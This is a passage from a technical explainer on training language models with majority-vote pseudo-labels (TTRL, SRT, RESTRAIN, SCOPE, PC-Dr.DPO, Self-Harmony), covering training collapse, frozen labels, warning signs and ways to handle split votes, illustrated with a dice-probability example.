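With 174 problems, a single accuracy measurement has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to choose between two similar versions of the model. Early stopping also requires some gold labels, and it can only preserve the best result so far.

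Another option is to freeze the labels. One version of SRT took all its votes from the model before self-training began. That version was about as accurate as standard SRT and more stable, probably because a model that always answered "1" would be rewarded only on problems whose stored answer was 1.

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels also suggest that fixed labels are harder to exploit. Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 70% of a set of gold labels with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science, while Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong. A model can thus learn from mostly wrong labels, at least if its own answers can't change them.

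Wilson and colleagues viewed frozen labels less favorably. In their experiments, these labels were nearly as accurate as new votes but delivered "far less of the gold update". They link the difference to votes becoming more concentrated during training.

A frozen label can become less useful as the model improves. Suppose the untrained model's vote picked a wrong answer, but 12 of the current model's 16 rollouts are now correct and two still give the old answer. A new vote would reward the 12 correct rollouts, but the frozen label rewards the two wrong ones and makes the correct ones slightly less likely. If none of the rollouts give the old answer, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

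The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy after long training, while Wilson and colleagues measured the updates in a run of only 26 steps. If frozen labels only make the updates smaller, longer training or an optimizer such as Adam can make up for some of the difference.

The better choice of labels may also change during training. New votes are better while the model is improving, but the old labels are more accurate once the new votes start to favor the same answer to every question. SRT's run reached that stage, while Wilson and colleagues' run ended long before it.

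The two groups' results would really conflict if frozen labels pushed the model in a wrong direction instead of only making the updates smaller, because longer training wouldn't fix that. The groups also used different models. To settle the question, researchers could train the same model with each kind of label until the run with new votes collapses, then compare the runs' updates and held-out accuracy.

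One compromise is to update the labels only occasionally, as ScPO does by collecting new votes between rounds. Wilson and colleagues also mention Co-rewarding, one of several variants designed to make training more stable.

### Warning signs during training

Many of the measurements that change during a collapse also change during healthy training. In Wilson and colleagues' gold-label run, which did not collapse, the average vote share rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps, although the majority answer remained correct on only about a third of the problems. The share of rollouts with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% and then fell back to 68%.

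Token entropy is also hard to interpret. It rose when SRT collapsed on DAPO, but in He and colleagues' main experiment it fell faster with the majority reward than with gold labels.

| Warning sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls on a small set with gold labels | The model is getting worse at the task | The cause, or small changes in accuracy |
| The average vote share jumps | The rollouts suddenly agree much more often | Whether they agree on correct answers |
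| The KL divergence from the base model jumps | The model's outputs have changed a lot | Whether the change is harmful |
| Token entropy rises or falls sharply | The text has become more random or more predictable | Whether the final answers are still correct |
| The same final answer appears on many unrelated problems | The model may be moving towards a constant answer | Wrong answers that differ between problems |
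| The final answer contradicts the reasoning | The answer no longer follows from the work | Errors that appear in both the reasoning and the answer |
| Fewer rollouts have a readable answer | Responses are running too long or losing their format | A collapse in which every answer is readable |

Counting a model's final answers across different problems is the most direct way to test whether it gives the same answer to every question, and it doesn't require gold labels. If "1" makes up 3% of all answers early in training and 40% later, on problems drawn at random from the same dataset, the problems are unlikely to explain the increase. The test is less sensitive on multiple-choice questions because each option is already common.

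Rahman and colleagues recommend watching for a reward that has stopped rising while accuracy on other problems stays flat. They take this as a sign that the model has little more to gain from reinforcement learning. A team that sees this sign could stop training before a collapse, although it can't use the sign to predict when a collapse will come.

The jumps in reward and KL divergence give less warning. In SRT's run on DAPO, they came at about the same time as the fall in accuracy, so a team relying on them would need a saved earlier version of the model.

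## How can split-vote problems be kept and used?

Early stopping and frozen labels limit the damage from wrong votes but don't improve the votes. Other methods keep split-vote problems in training and try to learn from them by using more information than the winning answer.

The earlier die problem, which asks for the chance of at least one six in two rolls, shows how these methods differ. Suppose six of 16 rollouts add 1/6 twice and answer 1/3, five correctly answer 11/36, and five answer 5/18, which is the chance of exactly one six. TTRL uses 1/3 as the label, so each of the six wrong rollouts that gave this answer gets an advantage of +1.29, and each of the five correct rollouts gets −0.77.

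### Using the whole vote

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, let every answer serve as the label in turn. For each distinct answer $a_j$, their program computes the GRPO loss as if $a_j$ were correct, and then adds up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = u_x \sum_j w_j\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(x, a_j), \qquad w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_\ell g(f_\ell)}.$$

Here $f_j$ is the fraction of rollouts that gave answer $a_j$, and $g$ is a bell curve that gives more weight to common answers. The factor $u_x$ shrinks the whole update on problems where the untrained model's vote share was low. It stays fixed because a version that updated it during training collapsed after about 100 steps.

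Yu and colleagues use a width of 0.5 for the bell curve but don't state its centre. If the centre is 1, the three answers to the die problem get weights of 37%, 31% and 31%. The table shows the resulting advantages.

| Rollouts | Label 1/3 | Label 11/36 | Label 5/18 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with 1/3 | +1.29 | −0.67 | −0.67 | +0.05 |
| 5 with 11/36 | −0.77 | +1.48 | −0.67 | −0.03 |
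| 5 with 5/18 | −0.77 | −0.67 | +1.48 | −0.03 |

The pushes almost cancel. RESTRAIN still slightly favours the wrong leading answer but barely penalises the correct rollouts. The problem stays in training but has very little effect, much as it would under ScPO with a weight of 1/16.

Under a separate rule, if no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes, every rollout receives an advantage of −1, on the assumption that all of them are wrong. This penalty doesn't apply to the die problem, but it would apply to an AIME problem whose 16 rollouts all gave different answers.

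Yu and colleagues used RESTRAIN to train two base models on 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for TTRL and 51.4% for gold labels. OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base reached 35.8%, compared with 30.6% for TTRL and 39.6% for gold labels. The near-tie with gold labels on the first model depends on the two science benchmarks. On the four mathematics benchmarks alone, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 46.1% with RESTRAIN, 40.0% with TTRL and 49.0% with gold labels. TTRL collapsed after about 50 steps in these runs, so some of RESTRAIN's gain over it probably comes from avoiding collapse.

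They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct directly on test problems, where RESTRAIN averaged 41.4% and TTRL 35.3%. They say all these scores come from greedy decoding, but the TTRL scores match the 16-rollout averages that Zuo and colleagues published, so the comparison may mix two decoding methods.

RESTRAIN needs little extra sampling because it reuses the same 16 rollouts for every label and adds only one round of votes from the untrained model. Choosing its settings is harder. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base when one setting changes to the next value tested.

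| Setting | Next lower value | Chosen value | Next higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the bell curve | 0.25: 42.2% | 0.5: 51.0% | 1: 37.0% |
| Size of the penalty | 0.1: 44.0% | 1: 51.0% | 2: 39.1% |
| Votes needed to avoid the penalty | 2: 42.5% | 3: 51.0% | 5: 43.0% |

Each of these changes removes most or all of the advantage over TTRL. A team without gold labels would have no obvious way to find the right combination, and the same values may not suit another model or dataset.

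One of these experiments shows the effect of dropping uncertain problems. With the penalty set to zero, the model ignored the problems with the most scattered votes and averaged 41.7%. Without the rule, it trained on those problems like any others and averaged 42.1%. Dropping them made almost no difference, while penalising their rollouts added about nine points.

SCOPE takes a different approach and tries to pick a better label. Its creators, Weiqin Wang, Yile Wang and colleagues, whose paper is also titled *Beyond Majority Voting*, weight each vote by the model's confidence while writing the solution. At each token, the confidence is

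$$C_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_t(j),$$

where $P_t(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. A high value means high certainty, which may look backwards. When one token has nearly all the probability, the others in the top $k$ have almost none, and their negative logarithms are large. The program averages this number within each paragraph of a solution and then across paragraphs. The answer with the highest total confidence becomes the label.

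On the die problem, 11/36 overtakes 1/3 if the five rollouts that gave it are on average more than 20% more confident than the six that gave 1/3. Earlier results from PaLM and Bahuguna's tests cast doubt on whether correct rollouts tend to be more confident, although those tests measured confidence differently from SCOPE.

SCOPE also divides its 64 rollouts into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own label. To choose each label, the program draws 32 rollouts at random from all 64, with repeats allowed, and holds a weighted vote. If the 64 rollouts split in the same proportions as the die vote and all had equal confidence, 1/3 would win roughly half of these votes and the other two answers about a quarter each, so some correct rollouts would earn a reward. The program chooses the subgroup size by balancing how many rollouts match their subgroup's label against how many different labels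 the subgroups produce.

Across AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500, SCOPE averaged 41.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 37.0% for TTRL, and 62.2% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 58.2%. Its gains over TTRL were about two points with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. EVOL-RL, the method that rewards unusual reasoning, matched TTRL's average on Qwen3-8B in the same tests. SCOPE uses about 10% more computation than TTRL.

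The subgroups seem to matter more than the confidence weights. For the two models tested on the two AIME sets, confidence weighting without subgroups changed TTRL's scores by −0.5 to +1.2 points. Subgroups with plain votes added 0.6 to 3.9 points, and the full method added 3.6 to 6.0. Label accuracy improved only modestly. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, it was 25.4% with TTRL and 30.7% with SCOPE, so most labels were still wrong.

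### Updating more cautiously

PC-Dr.DPO, from Wang, Wang and colleagues, adjusts how strongly the model trains on a problem to the problem's vote share. It learns from pairs of rollouts, like ScPO, with one rollout that gave the chosen answer and one that gave another. Let $\nu_i$ be the current model's preference for the winner of pair $i$, measured relative to the model at the start of the training step. It is 1/2 if the preference hasn't changed since then. The weight of each pair is

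$$\bar{w}_i = \frac{\nu_i^{1/\beta_x}}{\sum_k \nu_k^{1/\beta_x}}, \qquad \beta_x = 2 \times \text{vote share}.$$

A low vote share gives a small $\beta_x$, which concentrates the weight on pairs that the model already ranks in agreement with the label. Each pair's contribution to the update is proportional to $1-\nu_i$, which is small for these pairs, so the update on the problem tends to shrink.

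The reduction is mild. If a problem has two pairs, with preferences of 0.8 and 0.4, the average push, $\sum_i \bar{w}_i(1-\nu_i)$, is 0.40 with equal weights, 0.35 after a 12–4 vote and 0.31 after a 6–5–5 vote. Every preference is 1/2 at the start of each training step, so the vote share has no effect until after the model's first update within that step.

Replacing the adjustable $\beta_x$ with a constant lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. With only one model tested, it's hard to tell how much of the AMC drop is noise.

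PC-Dr.DPO can also choose a different label than the plain vote would. For each rollout, the program calculates how much more probable the last update made it, then adds up these changes for each answer. The answer with the highest total becomes the label. On the die problem, 11/36 could win despite having one vote fewer, but only if recent training had already moved the model toward that answer. The evidence still comes from the model itself, and earlier wrong labels may have shaped it.

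The method also saves a problem's rollouts the first time they all agree. If a later vote picks a different answer, the model trains on the saved rollouts instead. This raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 56.3% to 58.4% on MATH-500. It protects correct answers that the model might otherwise lose, but it is equally protective of wrong answers that were once unanimous.

Wang, Wang and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks and report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations (18 wins, four ties and two cases in which every method collapsed). On MATH-500, it led TTRL by 0.3 to 2.4 points. Both methods sampled 32 rollouts per problem, so the gain required no extra ones. The largest leads came where TTRL had made the model much worse. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ended at 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO and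 10.9% with TTRL. Caution may therefore help more to prevent failures than to improve runs that are already going well.

### Asking the question in other words

When most rollouts share a mistake, recounting or reweighting them can't reveal much about it. In *Self-Harmony*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) look for new evidence by having the model reword the question and solve it again. They expect a correct answer to appear under both wordings and a wrong one to depend more on the phrasing.

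If $p_0(a)$ and $p_1(a)$ are an answer's shares under the original and new wordings, the label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

$$h(a) = \frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}.$$

The harmonic mean is zero for any answer that never appears under one of the wordings. Suppose the model misreads the reworded die problem as asking for two sixes. Ten of 16 new rollouts answer 1/36, four answer 11/36, and 1/3 and 5/18 get one vote each. In a plain count of all 32 votes, 1/36 would beat 11/36 by ten votes to nine. Under the harmonic mean, 1/36 scores zero because it got no votes under the original wording, and 11/36 wins with a score of 0.28, against 0.11 for 1/3.

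The harmonic mean helps only with this sort of vote. When there are only two answers, it always picks the same answer as a plain count of both sets. In ablations on MATH-500, replacing it with ordinary majority voting lowered the score by 1.2 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

The premise that correct answers survive rewording is partly true. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested two stronger models on a sample of GSM8K problems, in original and reworded form. Rewording lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.4% to 87.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 99.2% to 87.9%. The researchers take the consistency of about 88% as confirmation that the rewordings preserve the meaning. But these models rarely fail on GSM8K, so many of the new errors probably came from rewordings that changed the problem. In one original, the solver must work out what a kitten has cost its owner from the prices of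 spaying, vaccines and broken vases. The rewording mentions these expenses but leaves out every number.

The other half of the premise, that wrong answers change when the question is reworded, has weaker support. Wang, Huang and colleagues found that several models repeated correct answers across wordings more often than wrong ones. But in the test on financial questions described earlier, close to half of all errors were the same wrong answer under every wording. For example, a model that adds 1/6 twice would probably make the same mistake whether the question mentions dice or a board game.

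In its own tests, Self-Harmony nevertheless came first or tied for first in 28 of the 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, its lead over majority voting was 6.3 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and between 3 and 4.5 points for three other models, but only 0.1 for Qwen3-8B-Base. Both methods used the same number of rollouts, for example 16 per wording against 32 from the original question, so the lead doesn't come from more votes. The reworded rollouts take more compute to generate, because each contains a new version of the question as well as a solution.

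Co-rewarding also rewards agreement between a question and its rewording, but the evidence for it is weaker. It beat majority voting in 13 of the 30 combinations in the Self-Harmony tests and in only two of 30 in the PC-Dr.DPO tests. In the SCOPE tests, it averaged below TTRL on both models. All three comparisons come from teams promoting a competing method, and the Self-Harmony team used smaller models to write the rewordings instead of the original method's 32-billion-parameter model. Still, the results suggest that a second wording alone doesn't guarantee a better label.

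### Checking against outside evidence

For the die problem, a short program provides much better evidence than another vote, because it can list all 36 pairs of rolls and count the 11 that contain a six. With 11/36 as the label, each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.48 and each wrong one gets −0.67. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which warns that wrong answers can become entrenched, adds this kind of checking to TTRL.

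A tool runs only the check it is given, so a model that writes its own program may count pairs with exactly one six and confirm 5/18. The covariance question with two valid formulas would also stay ambiguous, because a program can apply either formula without error. Checking works best when the test is independent of the solution, as with substituting a number back into an equation. It requires at least one program run per question, or one per distinct answer, plus the tokens needed to write the code.

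A person can supply a gold label when no program can. In the earlier example of 100 problems, the half-vote filter removed 40. Gold labels for those 40 would confirm the majority answer on 10 and reverse the direction of training on the 18 where a minority answer was correct. They would not help with the other 12, which had no correct rollout to reward.

The Self-Harmony runs with gold labels show how much information the vote lacks. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 56.7% on AIME 2024 with gold labels and 24.2% with majority answers. On GPQA, the figures were 93.4% and 39.3%. The model trained on the test questions in both cases, so it could have memorised the gold answers, and the gap on new questions would be smaller.

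### What about a confident wrong majority?

A narrow vote gives some warning that the majority answer may be wrong, but a 15–1 vote for a wrong answer gives none. Shen and colleagues' audit of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that confident mistakes can be common. In the table below, the correct answer is one vote behind in the first case and has only one vote in the second. The RESTRAIN figures again assume a centre of 1 and leave out the factor $u_x$.

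| Method | 6–5–5 vote | 15–1 vote |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Each correct rollout gets −0.77 | The correct rollout gets −3.87 |
| RESTRAIN | Each correct rollout gets −0.03 | The correct rollout gets −2.73 |
| SCOPE, weighted vote | The correct answer wins with over 20% more confidence per rollout | It needs over 15 times the confidence |
| PC-Dr.DPO | A somewhat smaller update | Close to a full update |
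| Self-Harmony | The correct answer wins if the reworded vote clearly favours it | It wins only if the wrong answer disappears from the reworded vote |
| Correct tool result or gold label | Each correct rollout gets +1.48 | The correct rollout gets +3.87 |

RESTRAIN and PC-Dr.DPO mostly soften the update on uncertain votes. SCOPE can overturn a narrow majority but not a confident one. Self-Harmony can in principle overturn a confident majority if the mistake depends on one particular wording of the problem. Only outside evidence can reliably overturn a confident majority, and training still needs at least one correct rollout to reinforce.

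Training on the other problems in a batch may also correct some confident mistakes, as Wilson and colleagues found, but none of these labelling rules controls which mistakes are corrected.

### Deciding what to do with a split vote

The evidence supports trying low-effort checks first and saving gold labels for problems where they can change the outcome. No study appears to have tested the following steps together.

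1. **Recount.** Convert the answers to a common format and count again, in case differences in notation split the vote.
2. **Sample again.** Draw another 16 rollouts. If a different answer leads, neither vote is a safe label yet, and the combined count is a better guide than either one.
3. **Read the question.** Drop it if it lacks necessary information. If it allows two readings, rewrite it or drop it. A language model can flag candidates when there are too many for people to read.
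4. **Check the answer with a tool.** If a program can test the answers independently, train on the one that passes.
5. **Reword the question.** Make sure that each new version keeps every number and condition. If the same answer leads under each wording, keep the problem but give it less weight, for example in proportion to the winner's margin.
6. **Label the persistent disputes.** If two or three answers keep recurring and no check separates them, ask a person. One of the recurring answers has a fair chance of being correct, so the label will probably have rollouts to reinforce.
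7. **Postpone the rest.** If almost every rollout gives a different answer, leave the problem out for now and hold a new vote once the model has improved.

The die problem would leave this list at step 4, labeled 11/36. If no program were available, 1/3 might well get the most votes under every wording of the problem, and step 5 would then keep that wrong label at a reduced weight.

Confident mistakes never enter this procedure, because their votes aren't split. A team can estimate how common they are by getting gold labels for a random sample of high-agreement problems. With 100 labels and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is four percentage points. If accuracy is as low as it was on GPQA, the vote share is a poor guide to which problems need attention, and the team would do better to label problems from across the whole dataset, not only those with split votes.
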